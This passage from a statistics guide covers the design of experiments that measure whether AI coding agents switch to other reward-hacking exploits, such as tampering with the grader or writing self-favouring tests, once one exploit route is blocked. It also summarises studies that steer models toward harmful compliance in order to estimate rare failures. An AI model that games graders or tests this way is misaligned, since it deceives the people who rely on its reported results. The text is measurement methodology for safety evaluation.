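The open arm has only 2,000 rollouts, and the evaluator has to count each one only once when calculating the standard error. Adding up the rows of the table counts each one five times, giving 1,200 exploits in the open arm and 1,375 in the blocked arms, apparently out of 10,000 rollouts each. A z-test on those totals gives p = 0.0002. The correct standard error is 0.73 points, which gives p = 0.016 and a 95% interval from 0.3 to 3.2 points.

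The pooled result therefore supports rerouting at the 5% level. It is weaker evidence for special persistence, because the redistribution baselines for the five routes average about 0.35 percentage points above the open-arm rates, and the remaining difference of 1.4 points is just short of significance.

If the pooled test is significant, the evaluator can run the five route-level tests with Holm's method, again using the full 5%. The FDA calls this gatekeeping. It keeps the overall false-alarm rate at 5% because the evaluator tests the routes only after the pooled test is significant. In the example, the evaluator could conclude that agents reroute overall and in particular when A or B is closed. If the pooled test isn't significant, the route-level results can only suggest what to test in another experiment, however small their p-values are. In an FDA example, the first test has p = 0.59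 and the second has p = 0.001, but the second still doesn't count as significant.

That rule can miss an effect confined to one route, because pooling averages it with the routes that have no effect. Suppose blocking A raises the use of other routes by 3 points and the other four blocks do nothing. The average rise is 0.6 points, and the pooled test has about 13% power, compared with about 65% for the test of A alone, even with the Bonferroni correction. An evaluator who strongly suspects one route can divide the 5% significance level in advance, for example 4% for the pooled test and 1% for A.

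Pooling can also hide opposite effects, since a rise in one arm and a fall in another partly cancel out. The pooled rate also weights every exploit equally. The FDA warns that a combined result can come mainly from its least important component while a more serious component gets worse. For agents, a pooled rise could be mostly harmless probing, or a flat total could hide a shift from probing to tampering with the grader.

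Combining the alternatives within an arm also loses information. If all 58 extra exploits with A blocked had used route C, its uses would have risen from 60 to 118. The p-value would be below 0.0001, which is significant even after a Bonferroni correction for 20 tests, whereas the combined test for that arm gave a weaker 0.0040. Beigi and colleagues avoided this loss by reporting each of their three exploit families separately. If the extra uses were instead spread evenly over the four alternatives, the combined test would be more powerful. The evaluator should therefore report the full grid even if the main claim is based on the pooled result.

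### How large to make the open arm

Every comparison uses the open arm, so extra rollouts there improve all of them. Suppose there are $K$ blocked arms of $n$ rollouts each and an open arm of $n_0$. If the rates are similar, the variance of each difference is proportional to $1/n_0+1/n$. For a fixed total of $n_0+Kn$ rollouts, it is smallest when

$$n_0=\sqrt{K}\,n.$$

*Adding a treatment arm to an ongoing clinical trial* credits this rule to Dunnett. With five blocked arms, the open arm should be about 2.2 times as large as each of them. This ratio depends on the number of blocked arms, so it stays the same even if the evaluator makes 20 comparisons. Splitting the invented experiment's 12,000 rollouts this way would put about 3,700 in the open arm and 1,660 in each blocked arm, which gives each difference a 13% lower variance than an equal split would.

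Sharing the open arm saves more rollouts than optimizing its size. Five separate experiments with 2,000 rollouts per arm would take 20,000 rollouts. Sharing one open arm of the same size reduces the total to 12,000, and setting the arm sizes by the square-root rule reduces it to about 10,500 for the same precision.

The rule is only approximate for exploit rates. *Treatment selection in multi-arm multi-stage designs* notes that the square-root ratio is only locally optimal for yes-or-no outcomes. If blocking doubles a 2% rate, results from the blocked arms are noisier, so those arms should get a larger share of the rollouts than the rule gives them. The open arm should then be about 1.6 times as large as each blocked arm, which gives only about 4% less variance than equal arms.

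The pooled test, however, works best with a larger open arm, roughly as large as all the blocked arms together. In the invented example, the square-root rule gives a pooled variance about 12% above the minimum, compared with 65% for equal arms. An open arm about twice as large as each blocked arm is therefore a good choice when the plan includes both kinds of test. A larger open arm also gives more precise estimates of how often agents use each route, and the displaced share and the redistribution baseline both depend on those estimates.

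### Routes found by reading the transcripts

Even a careful plan will miss some exploits. In *Steering RL Training*, the model found at least six ways to write a test function in its own favour. Some returned without checking anything, some printed the values without comparing them, and others checked only the easy examples from the problem statement. Someone reading transcripts from a blocked arm might notice one of these, define it as a new route, and find it more common there than in the open arm.

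Testing that difference on the same transcripts is misleading, because the evaluator noticed the pattern partly for where it happened to occur. Suppose agents show 30 kinds of odd behaviour, each in six rollouts across two equal arms, and the block affects none of them. The chance that all six rollouts with a given behaviour fall in the blocked arm is 1 in 64, and the chance that this happens for at least one of the 30 is about 38%. Fisher's test would give that behaviour a p-value of about 0.03. Correcting for 30 tests would solve the problem, but a reader who notices one strange pattern doesn't know how many others would have seemed just as interesting.

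*How to Make Causal Inferences Using Texts* (Egami, Fong and colleagues, 2018) analyses this problem for experiments whose outcomes are documents. In the paper, a codebook is the rule that turns each text into categories. If researchers write the codebook and estimate the effect from the same documents, they can mistake noise for an effect. Also, with a different random assignment to the arms, they would have read different texts and might have written different categories. The measured outcome for one document then depends on which arms the other documents were in, which breaks a basic assumption of causal analysis.

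Their solution is to divide the documents at random. One part is for discovering categories, and the other is for estimating effects with the codebook already fixed. For a rerouting experiment, the procedure looks like this:

1. Before anyone reads a transcript, randomly reserve half of the rollouts in every arm.
2. Read the other half, if possible without knowing the arm, and write a definition of each new route that somebody else could apply.
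3. Fix the definitions and the tests, including any correction for several new routes.
4. Apply the definitions to the reserved half and report only those results as tests.

The evaluator can use the reserved half for only one test. If they revise the definition after seeing the results, they need new data to test the revised version.

Splitting the sample leaves fewer rollouts both for finding new routes and for testing them. With 2,000 rollouts per arm, the reserved half has 1,000 per arm. That is enough to detect a rise in a new route's rate from 0.5% to 2%, which requires about 860 per arm at 80% power, but not a rise from 2% to 3%. Rare routes may also be absent from the half that is read. A route with a rate of 0.2% has an 86% chance of appearing at least once in 1,000 transcripts, but only a 33% chance in 200.

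A fresh batch is usually better than splitting the existing data if the same model version is still available. The evaluator can read all of the original rollouts and choose the new sample size to suit the route they found. The new batch needs both arms, because comparing new blocked rollouts with the old open arm would reuse the data that suggested the route. If the claim is about new tasks, the batch should include new tasks, and an evaluator who splits the data should reserve whole tasks rather than half of the rollouts on each.

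Planning ahead can reduce the need for this. If the primary measure counts any exploit other than the blocked route, and the labelling instructions define an exploit in general terms, the pooled count already includes unexpected exploits. The evaluator then needs new data only to make a claim about a particular unexpected exploit.

### Preregistration and complete reporting

A preregistration is a dated plan that evaluators publish or deposit before they see the results. The FDA asks drug companies to specify in advance every outcome they will test and how they will analyse it. For a rerouting experiment, the plan should define each route, give the size of each arm, and name the primary test and the order of the other tests. It should also state the correction for multiple tests, how the evaluators will handle rollouts that use several routes or an unlisted one, and whether they will look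 at the results before the experiment ends.

Evaluators can still explore the data in other ways, as long as they label the results exploratory. An earlier draft of the FDA guidance (quoted by RAPS, a society for regulatory professionals) says such analyses can suggest hypotheses for later trials but don't give definitive results. It adds that the desire for a positive result can bias the choice of analysis.

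The report should give the counts for every route in every arm, including routes that no agent used and comparisons that found no significant difference. In the invented example, a reader who knows that there were five tests can multiply each p-value by five. Route A's 0.0040 becomes 0.02, which is still significant, but route B's 0.0108 becomes 0.054, which isn't. The reader couldn't make this adjustment if the evaluator published only route A's p-value and left out the number of tests. If the report leaves out null results, anyone who combines several studies will also overestimate how often agents reroute.

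## Getting an answer from fewer rollouts

Detecting a rise from 2% to 4% takes about 1,140 rollouts per arm with perfect labels. A judge that misses 10% of exploits and flags 1% of honest rollouts raises this to 1,750, and a Bonferroni correction for five blocked routes raises it to about 2,600. With five blocked arms and one open arm, the experiment needs about 15,600 rollouts. The *Reward Hacking Benchmark* reports costs of 5 to 50 dollars per episode on frontier models and gives that cost as the reason for its small samples. At those prices, the full design would cost 78,000 to 780,000 dollars.

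An evaluator who only wants to know whether the agent reroutes at all can run one pooled test, with 1,750 rollouts in the open arm and 350 in each of the five blocked arms. These 3,500 rollouts would cost $17,500 to $175,000. If people review every flag, the total falls to about 2,540 rollouts. To go lower, the evaluator has to collect the data differently, by stopping early, restarting agents from the moment they meet the block, or sampling from a model that misbehaves more often.

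### Why unplanned looks raise the false-alarm rate

Checking the results as they arrive and stopping once the p-value falls below 0.05 makes a false alarm more likely, because each look is another chance for one. If the block has no effect and the evaluator looks five times at equal intervals, the chance that at least one look is significant is about 14%. That is less than the 23% for five independent tests, because each look includes all the earlier data. With ten looks the chance is about 19%, and an evaluator willing to continue indefinitely will eventually find a significant result.

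Confidence intervals have the same problem. Hsu and Shekhar note in *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) that an ordinary interval has its stated coverage only if the sample size is chosen in advance.

### Group-sequential boundaries

A group-sequential design fixes the number of looks at the data in advance and uses a p-value threshold stricter than 0.05 at each one to keep the overall false-alarm rate at 5%. The Pocock version uses the same threshold every time, which is 0.016 for five looks. The O'Brien–Fleming version starts with a very strict threshold and ends close to 0.05, so it adds little to the maximum sample. To detect a rise from 2% to 4%, O'Brien–Fleming needs at most about 1,175 rollouts per arm and Pocock about 1,400, compared with 1,140 for a single test.

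In the invented example below, the evaluator looks after every 235 rollouts per arm. The last column is for the other two methods.

| Rollouts per arm | Exploits, open arm | Exploits, blocked arm | p-value | O'Brien–Fleming threshold | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 235 | 4 | 10 | 0.10 | 0.000005 | 3.5 |
| 470 | 8 | 20 | 0.021 | 0.0013 | 12 |
| 705 | 13 | 29 | 0.012 | 0.0084 | 22 |
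| 940 | 18 | 39 | 0.0047 | 0.023 | 50 |

The O'Brien–Fleming design stops at the fourth look, which saves 470 rollouts across the two arms compared with running the maximum number. Someone without a plan would have stopped at the second look.

If the rate really doubles, this design needs about 930 rollouts per arm on average, 18% fewer than a single test. If the block has no effect, the experiment nearly always runs to the end. The plan can include a futility rule, which stops the experiment when a significant result has become unlikely. This saves rollouts when the block has no effect, but slightly reduces power.

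An experiment that stops early tends to overstate the rise, because it is more likely to stop when chance has exaggerated it. The evaluator should therefore report an interval designed for sequential trials.

Each batch should contain the same mix of tasks, for example one rollout of every task in both arms. Each interim analysis should wait until every rollout in the batch has finished, because agents that reroute tend to finish later.

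### The sequential probability ratio test

After every rollout, the sequential probability ratio test compares how probable the data are under two specific hypotheses, and it stops when the ratio is high or low enough. *AgentAssay* (2026), a method for testing whether an AI agent has got worse, uses it to distinguish a pass rate of 90% from one of 80%. A fixed test needs about 109 trials. The paper gives an expected 52 trials for the sequential test if the agent is fine and 34 if it has got worse. The 34 looks too low, because Wald's formula, which is also a lower bound for any sequential test with the same error rates, gives about 54 in both cases. That is still about half as many trials as the fixed test needs.

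That example compares one unknown rate with fixed values, but a blocking experiment has two unknown rates. One solution is to run rollouts in pairs, one open and one blocked on the same task, and count only the pairs in which exactly one rollout uses an alternative exploit. If the block has no effect, that rollout is equally likely to be in either arm. If the block doubles a low rate, that rollout is in the blocked arm about two thirds of the time. The evaluator doesn't need to know the open-arm rate in advance.

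Each counted pair multiplies the likelihood ratio by $(2/3)/(1/2)=4/3$ if the exploit is in the blocked arm, and by $(1/3)/(1/2)=2/3$ if it is in the open arm. For 80% power and a 2.5% chance of wrongly finding a rise, the test stops and finds a rise if the ratio reaches 32, and stops without finding one if the ratio falls to 0.2. The last column of the table shows the ratio at each look, assuming that no pair has an exploit in both arms. The ratio passes 32 by the fourth look.

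Wald's approximation gives an average of about 700 rollouts per arm if the rate doubles from 2% to 4%, and about 630 if it stays at 2%. The average is highest, at about 1,000, when the true rate rises by around 40%, to about 2.8%, because such data fit neither hypothesis well. A single experiment can need many more rollouts than these averages, so the plan should set a maximum.

### Confidence sequences

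A confidence sequence is a series of intervals, one computed after each observation, with a stated probability (usually 95%) that every interval contains the true value. The evaluator can therefore stop at any time, for any reason, and report the current interval. *AV-AIVAT* (2026) uses confidence sequences to evaluate game-playing agents and ends each evaluation once the interval is narrow enough.

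Hsu and Shekhar construct their sequences from bets. In a blocking experiment, a hypothetical gambler could start with one unit of money. For each counted pair, the gambler bets a third of their current money, at even odds, that the exploit is in the blocked arm. A win multiplies the money by 4/3 and a loss by 2/3, so the gambler's wealth equals the likelihood ratio in the table. If the block has no effect, the bets are fair, and by Ville's inequality the chance of ever reaching 40 units is at most 1 in 40, or 2.5%. In the example, the gambler's wealth reaches 50 by the fourth look. To get an interval, the evaluator plays a similar game against every possible size of the rise and keeps the sizes that the gambler has not won enough to rule out.

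This flexibility removes most of the saving. If the rate doubles, reaching 40 units takes about 1,060 rollouts per arm on average, almost as many as the fixed design needs. But the experiment has no planned end, and an evaluator who keeps going will almost surely detect a real doubling, which the fixed design misses 20% of the time.

*Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (2026) extends this by using e-values, the quantities behind such bets, to let auditors choose what to test next based on earlier results. Hsu and Shekhar tried a similar idea with benchmark questions, using earlier models' results to pick the most informative ones, but on some datasets choosing questions at random worked better. An evaluator with no strong reason to favour particular tasks can therefore keep the simple design.

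Planned stopping can also help with discovering routes. *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design* (Colombi, Beraha and colleagues, 2026) studies how common an unseen category could still be. If there are $M$ possible categories, then after $n$ samples every unseen one has a rate below about $\ln(M/\alpha)/n$, with confidence $1-\alpha$. For 30 possible routes, about 640 open-arm rollouts are enough to say with 95% confidence that any route not yet seen has a rate below 1%, provided the list of routes is complete. For an unlimited number of categories, the paper shows that no useful bound of this simple kind exists and gives one that uses the observed counts.

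### Restarting at the block

Stopping early saves rollouts, but most of the remaining ones still provide no information about rerouting. If agents try the blocked route in only 20% of rollouts in the blocked arm, they never encounter the block in the other 80%. A 2-point rise in the rerouting rate across all rollouts is then a 10-point rise among those where agents encounter the block.

Suppose agents that try the route use another exploit 2% of the time when the route is open and 12% when it is blocked. Detecting that rise takes about 100 rollouts per arm in which the agent tries the route. One rollout in five meets that condition, so each arm needs about 500 rollouts in total, fewer than half of the 1,140 needed for the overall comparison.

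Like any comparison limited to agents that try the route, this one is fair only if the agents cannot see the block until they make the attempt, and only if they are compared with open-arm rollouts that also tried the route.

Restarting from partway through a run saves more. The evaluator runs the agent normally until it first tries the route, saves that state, and then runs several continuations from it. The attempt succeeds in some continuations and is blocked in others, but all of them share the same prefix, which is everything before the attempt.

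Continuations of one prefix form a group, like repeated rollouts on one task, because they share the task, the agent's plan and any half-finished code. If the agent found a file of leaked answers during the prefix, most of the continuations may use it. A hundred continuations from one prefix therefore mostly show what happens after that prefix.

The variance formula for paired tasks applies here, with prefixes in place of tasks. Suppose the block raises the use of other exploits by 50 percentage points on one prefix in five and has no effect on the rest, for an average rise of 10 points. The table shows what is needed for 80% power if each continuation uses half as much compute as a full rollout.

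| Continuations per prefix, each condition | Prefixes needed | Full rollouts to find them | Continuations | Total cost, in full rollouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98 | 490 | 196 | 590 |
| 3 | 54 | 270 | 324 | 430 |
| 10 | 38 | 190 | 760 | 570 |
| 50 | 33 | 165 | 3,300 | 1,800 |

The best design takes about as much compute as 430 full rollouts, compared with about 2,280 for two ordinary arms. Running more than a few continuations per prefix uses more compute but adds little information. These totals assume the prefixes are independent. If several come from the same task, the evaluator needs more prefixes and should treat each task as one group in the analysis.

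To convert the result back to an overall rise, the evaluator multiplies it by the share of rollouts that try the route, which is also an estimate. The prefixes must come from all the rollouts that tried the route or from a random sample of them, because choosing only those that look suspicious would bias the result.

### What restarts look like in practice

Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, restarted coding agents in this way, but measured success rather than cheating. To find the step at which a failed run was lost, they took 47 failed runs of one agent and ran an average of 331 continuations per run from various steps (15,576 in total), recording how often the agent still succeeded.

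Each continuation gave the agent its recorded history with nothing added, the remaining step budget and a new sampling seed. Shen and colleagues rebuilt the files by rerunning the recorded commands in a fresh container, then checked every output and the changed files against the originals. The rebuild succeeded for 70 of 94 runs (74%). The other 24 printed values that changed from one run to the next. *MiRL* (2026), a method for training terminal agents from the point where they misbehaved, rebuilds states in the same way because saving a container at every step would take too much storage.

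A blocking experiment needs only one saved state per rollout, and the harness can detect the attempt that triggers the block. Evaluators can therefore save the container at that moment instead of discarding runs that can't be replayed. But a container image doesn't include running programs or outside services, so a task that depends on them may still not restart correctly.

In a blocking experiment, the continuation should start before the agent reacts to the block. If the saved history already includes a thought such as "I'll look for another way in", the agent has partly made the decision that the evaluator wants to measure. *AURA-Eval* (2026), which tests how agents respond to risks, similarly cuts some of its recorded runs just before the agent's thoughts about the decision being tested.

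Shen and colleagues checked that continuations from the beginning succeeded about as often as ordinary runs, a useful test for any restart system. They also show how much grouping by task can widen an interval. In one analysis of 162 labels that judges gave to failed runs, 81% marked a step after the decisive one or a step where the agent's chances did not fall. Treating the labels as independent gives an interval of 75% to 87%, while resampling whole tasks gives 70% to 92%, nearly twice as wide.

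Restarts don't require access to the model's weights, the numbers learned in training. But if a provider hides the model's reasoning, the evaluator may be unable to restore everything the agent had in its context. The model also has to reread the whole history, which adds compute even when only a few steps remain.

### Importance sampling

Importance sampling makes the exploit itself more common. The evaluator samples from an altered model that cheats more often, then corrects for the alteration.

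Let $p(x)$ be the probability that the original model produces rollout $x$, and $q(x)$ the probability that the altered model does. Let $h(x)$ be 1 if the rollout contains an exploit and 0 otherwise. The original model's exploit rate is

$$\mu=\sum_x p(x)\,h(x)=\sum_x q(x)\,\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}\,h(x).$$

The second sum is the average of $\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}h(x)$ over rollouts from the altered model. So the evaluator draws $k$ rollouts from that model and calculates

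$$\hat\mu=\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\frac{p(x_i)}{q(x_i)}\,h(x_i).$$

The ratio $p/q$ is called the importance weight. The estimate is correct on average as long as the altered model can produce every exploit that the original can.

Suppose the original model cheats in 2% of rollouts and the altered one in 40%, and that each exploit is exactly 20 times as likely under the altered model. Each exploit from the altered model then counts as 1/20, so the estimate of the original model's cheating rate averages 40% divided by 20, or 2%. The variance is about 33 times smaller than with ordinary sampling, so the evaluator needs about 1/33 as many rollouts for the same precision.

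Real importance weights are uneven. Suppose that 1.9% of the original model's rollouts cheat by one route and 0.1% by another. The altered model raises the first rate to 38% but lowers the second to 0.001%, so each rollout that cheats by the second route has an importance weight of 100. In 99% of experiments with 1,000 rollouts from the altered model, the second route never appears, and the estimate is about 1.9% with a misleadingly small standard error. In the other 1%, the estimate jumps to about 12%. The average over many experiments is correct, but the variance is about five times as large as with ordinary sampling.

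This is a serious weakness for measuring rerouting, because the agent may turn to the second route. An evaluator might use a model that has learned to cheat in training, but it may strongly favour one route, as Beigi and colleagues' copies did, and so be a poor sampler for any other.

Long rollouts make the weights more uneven, because a rollout's importance weight is the product of the ratios for all the tokens the agent wrote. The environment's responses cancel out because they have the same probabilities under both models. Suppose the logarithm of each token's ratio varies independently with a standard deviation of 0.05. A sample of 100-token rollouts is then about as informative as an evenly weighted sample 78% of its size. At 1,000 tokens this falls to 8%, and at 10,000 it is almost zero.

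### Importance sampling on language models

*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, ICML 2026) tested the method on 313 harmful requests and five open models. Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests when asked each one once with greedy decoding (temperature 0). With ordinary sampling, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them when asked each one 10,000 times.

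To make harmful answers more common, Angell and colleagues steered the model away from refusing by adding a vector to its internal activations. They kept the weights more even by mixing the altered model's probabilities with the original's, or by switching back to the original model after the first few tokens, which makes the ratio 1 for every later token. They used a tenth of the requests to choose the strength of each change.

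Their estimates matched those from ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and they report estimating probabilities around 1 in 10,000 from 500 samples. The reference values for events that rare are imprecise, since 10,000 ordinary samples contain one such event on average. The comparison also left out requests for which ordinary sampling found no harmful answer, so it doesn't test the rarest cases.

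The method requires the model's weights. Angell and colleagues tested it only on single replies from models without extended reasoning, and they leave agents to future work. For a blocking experiment, it might help to use the altered model only for the first few decisions after a restart, so that fewer ratios are multiplied together, but they did not test this.

*Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (Yang, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) changes the model's weights instead of its activations. Training pushes the model towards the rare event, while a penalty limits how far it moves from the original. The penalty gets stronger when the importance weights become too uneven. Unlike the steering method, this approach doesn't need examples of the event to start with.

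The tests covered more than 300 events on GPT-2 Small and a 2.6-billion-parameter Gemma-2 model. For one kind of event, with probabilities between 1 in 10 million and 1 in a billion, the method was on average over 800 times as efficient as ordinary sampling, even with training included. Once trained, it used 128 samples on GPT-2 to estimate the probabilities of events rarer than 1 in 10 million, with a 95th-percentile error of 1.2 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 16. That is impressive for events that ordinary sampling would almost certainly miss, but far too imprecise to distinguish 2% from 4%. The paper is motivated by autonomous agents, but the models it tested only generated text.

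### Interpolating between two models

*Predicting Rare LLM Failures with 30× Fewer Rollouts* (Pernice and Aranguri, 2026) avoids importance weights. Pernice and Aranguri took Qwen 3 4B and a less safe version of it, made by removing the internal direction for refusal, and mixed the scores that the two models give each possible next token. The mixture is the less safe model at a setting of 0 and the original at 1.

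They measured how often intermediate mixtures complied with harmful requests, fitted a straight line to the logarithm of the rate, and extended the line to 1, the original model. If the rates at 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8 were 20%, 8% and 3.2%, for example, each step of 0.1 would multiply the rate by 0.4, and the line would predict a rate of 0.51% for the original model.

The claim of 30 times fewer rollouts applies to ranking requests, a narrower task than measuring rates because a good ranking doesn't require accurate rates. The researchers took requests that the original model never complied with in 100 attempts and tried to predict which would get at least one harmful answer in 100,000. Their method ranked the requests as well as ordinary sampling did with up to 30 times as many rollouts. It also beat importance sampling, but the researchers drew those samples directly from the less safe model,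 without the tuning that Angell and colleagues used.

The straight line is an empirical pattern, and Pernice and Aranguri acknowledge that it may not hold elsewhere. If each of the last two steps in the example halved the rate, the true value would be 0.8%, more than one and a half times the prediction. An error like that in only one arm could be mistaken for rerouting or hide it. The method needs token scores from both models. Pernice and Aranguri suggest using it for conversations with several turns but tested it only on single replies.

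### Multilevel splitting

Multilevel splitting divides a rare event into a series of more common steps. Suppose 20% of agents meet the block, 25% of those look for another route, and 40% of those use one. The evaluator estimates each rate separately and multiplies them to get the probability of the whole sequence, which is 0.20 × 0.25 × 0.40, or 2%. *Sequential Monte Carlo for Resilient Networks* (2026) describes the general procedure for computer simulations, which is to save a checkpoint whenever a run reaches the next level and then start new runs from the checkpoints. Restarting at the block is the simplest version, with one intermediate level.

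The gain is larger for rarer events. With 100 runs at each of the three levels, the relative error is about 29% if all the runs are independent. Ordinary sampling would need about 580 rollouts for the same precision, compared with 300 partial runs here. For an event with a probability of 1 in 10,000, 400 runs split across four levels of 10% each would give a relative error of 60%. Ordinary sampling would need about 28,000 rollouts to match that. Runs from the same checkpoint are not independent, so the real gains are smaller.

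The agent also has to pass through each level before the event occurs. This calculation would miss an agent that uses another route without first looking for one. For many kinds of misbehaviour, there is no obvious measure of how close an agent has come.

Three recent studies handle this problem differently. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) uses a model's internal activations to measure how close the model is to producing a particular token. The paper tests models with one, two and four layers. The best estimator depended on whether underestimates were penalised more heavily than overestimates, so an evaluator worried about missing a danger might reasonably prefer one that tends to overestimate.

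*SCARCE* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) learns the measure from examples and gives an upper bound that remains valid if the evaluator stops early. In a test on chatbot jailbreak attempts that used the hidden states of a safety classifier, the average error against the reference values was 2.6%. But those values were uncertain by about 28% either way, so the true error could be much larger.

In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) used a method that needs only the model's replies. They measured severity by reply length and repetition, and applied the length measure to GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. As few as 200 evaluations were enough for an estimate. However, they used greedy decoding, so the randomness came from artificially generated prompts. A blocking experiment is meant to measure how often an agent misbehaves on given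 tasks, which this method doesn't do.

### Choosing a method for an agent experiment

| Method | Access needed | What the researchers tested |
|---|---|---|
| Restarts (Shen and colleagues) | Replies and a restorable environment | Coding agents, measuring success |
| Importance sampling by steering (Angell and colleagues) | Model weights | Single replies |
| Iterative Unalignment (Yang and colleagues) | Model weights | Text from small models |
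| Interpolation (Pernice and Aranguri) | Token scores from two models | Single replies from a small model |
| Splitting on activations (Parulekar and Liu) | Model internals | Single tokens from very small models |
| SCARCE (Wang and colleagues) | Internals of a safety classifier | Digit images and jailbreak attempts |
| Splitting on prompts (Eshra and colleagues) | Replies only | Single replies, including from frontier models |

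Only the restart study used agents that take many steps with tools, and it did not measure exploits. The large savings reported for the other methods were mostly for events much rarer than 2%. When a behaviour occurs in a few percent of rollouts, ordinary sampling already finds some cases, so there is less to gain.

For rates in that range, restarts are usually the best choice if agents can't see the block beforehand and the evaluator can restore the environment. Testing one route in the example above this way would cost $2,150 to $21,500 at the benchmark's prices, assuming accurate labels. If agents can see the block in advance, planned stopping is safer. If the rate really doubles, five O'Brien–Fleming looks would reduce the pooled test with reviewed flags from 2,540 rollouts to an average of about 2,080, which would cost $10,400 to $104,000.

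An evaluator with access to the model's weights could try importance sampling for much rarer exploits, but should first compare its estimates with ordinary sampling's on a task where the exploit is common enough to count directly. The comparison should cover each route separately, because a method can estimate the total rate correctly and still miss the route agents use after a block.

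## From a measured rate to deployment scale

Suppose an evaluator blocks a route and sees no rerouting in 300 rollouts where agents meet the block. An agent that reroutes in 1 of 300 attempts on average would produce the same result 37% of the time. The evaluator therefore can't multiply the measured rate of 0% by the number of tasks in deployment and conclude that no deployed agent will ever reroute.

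### What zero events allow

If the true rate is $p$, the chance that $n$ independent rollouts contain no events is $(1-p)^n$. The upper 95% limit is the rate at which this chance falls to 5%:

$$(1-p)^n=0.05,\qquad\text{so}\qquad n\ln(1-p)=\ln 0.05\approx-3.$$

For small $p$, $\ln(1-p)$ is close to $-p$, so the limit is about $3/n$. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended this "rule of three" to surgeons for samples of more than 30 patients. For 0 in 300, the limit is 1%. (The two-sided intervals in earlier sections allow only 2.5% on each side, which makes the limit about $3.7/n$, or 1.2% here.)

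Anand, Wang and Du (2026), in *What Structurally Breaks an Agent?*, give an example where we can calculate the true rate. They ran simple programs, not AI models, on workflows of eight operations. In one kind, four operations had to come before the other four. A program that picks the order at random has a 1 in 70 chance (1.43%) of getting this right, but it never succeeded in 256 trials, which happens about 2.5% of the time. The rule of three gives an upper limit of 1.17%, below the true rate, so this is one of the 5% of cases in which the rule fails. The upper end of the Wilson interval, 1.48%, is just above the true rate.

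The researchers' bootstrap interval did much worse, because resampling results with no successes can't produce one. In the test runs, the program always succeeded on one of four kinds of workflow and never on the others, so its measured average was 25%. The interval ran from 25.00% to 25.00% and missed the true average of 25.37%.

The trials in this study are also easy to overcount. The program went through the same 256 random orders under 24 variations of the task, and the variations had no effect on whether an order was valid. Someone who treated all 6,144 runs as independent would get an upper limit of 0.05%, about 1/29 of the true rate.

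*The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that using the upper limit in every later calculation can lead to poor predictions and decisions, even though it may seem cautious. Suppose one block has no reroutings in 300 rollouts and another has 15 in 3,000. The upper limits are 1% and about 0.8%, so a developer who compares limits would choose the second block, mainly because it was tested more. The paper recommends using the whole distribution of plausible rates, with a prior based on what is already known. The choice of prior matters a good deal when the count is zero. After 0 in 300, a uniform prior gives an expected rate of 0.33%, and the Jeffreys prior, another standard choice, gives 0.17%.

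Limits also become too pessimistic when evaluators add them together, as *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* points out. If five routes each have 300 clean rollouts, each has a limit of about 1%, and the five limits add up to 5%. But if the five actual rates added up to 1%, the chance of 1,500 clean rollouts would be just under 5%, so the limit for the sum is also about 1%.

### Projecting the number of events

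When there are some events to count, the projection is a product of three numbers:

$$\text{expected events}=\text{deployed tasks}\times\text{share that meet the block}\times\text{rerouting rate}.$$

If agents run a million tasks in deployment and encounter the block in 2% of them, they encounter it 20,000 times. If they rerouted in 3 of 300 test rollouts where they encountered the block, the measured rate is 1%, which projects to 200 rerouting events. The exact 95% confidence interval for that rate is 0.21% to 2.9%, or about 40 to 580 events.

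That range allows only for sampling error in the rerouting rate. Developers can often measure the share of tasks that meet the block from many usage logs, but if the 2% came from 6 of 300 logged tasks, the range widens to about 30 to 740. A single labelling error also changes the projection, which falls to 133 if one of the three reroutings was a false alarm. If some of these agents would have used the other route anyway, the evaluator has to use the displaced share to project how many events the block causes.

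*Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* makes the same kind of projection for chatbots, multiplying the number of queries by the failure rate. It repeats the calculation with three definitions of failure. The strictest counts only harmful answers, the next adds other failures to refuse, and the broadest also includes gibberish. A projection of exploits should likewise state whether it counts attempts or successes.

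### The chance of at least one event

If agents meet the block $n$ times and reroute independently at rate $r$, the chance of at least one rerouting is

$$1-(1-r)^n\approx 1-e^{-nr},$$

where $nr$ is the expected number of events. The chance is about 10% with 0.1 expected events, 63% with one, 95% with three and over 99% with five. It approaches certainty quickly because every additional task multiplies the chance of a completely clean deployment by $1-r$. With 200 expected events, that chance is practically zero.

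Testing can rarely rule out even one event. To keep the chance of at least one event below 5% over 20,000 blocked tasks, the rate must be below about 1 in 390,000. By the rule of three, showing this would take about 1.2 million clean rollouts, nearly 60 times the number of blocked tasks in deployment. Yang and colleagues consider a larger deployment, in which more than a billion people run agents continuously and even a one-in-a-billion failure could happen many times. For most exploits, the number of events and the harm from each are therefore more useful than the chance of at least one, which matters mainly when a single event would be catastrophic.

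### Two agents with the same average

Suppose one agent has a 1% chance of rerouting on every run of any task, and another always reroutes on 1% of tasks and never on the rest. If the evaluator runs 300 different tasks once each, the number of reroutings has the same distribution for both agents, so no statistical test can distinguish them.

Two agents with the same average rerouting rate of 1% can behave very differently in deployment. Suppose the first reroutes in 1% of runs on every task, while the second always reroutes on 1% of tasks and never on the rest. If a company runs the same 50 tasks 400 times each, both agents will reroute 200 times on average. The first will almost certainly reroute between 150 and 250 times. The second has a 61% chance of never rerouting, because the company may have none of the tasks that trigger it, but otherwise it will reroute at least 400 times.

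Repeating a few tasks reveals the difference. If three tasks produced a rerouting, running each ten more times should give about 0.3 reroutings in total from the first agent and 30 from the second. Deciding which of the apparently clean tasks to repeat is harder. *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery* (2026) ranks such prompts using the initial results and features that prompts share, without first estimating a failure probability for each one.

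### Forecasting the riskiest tasks

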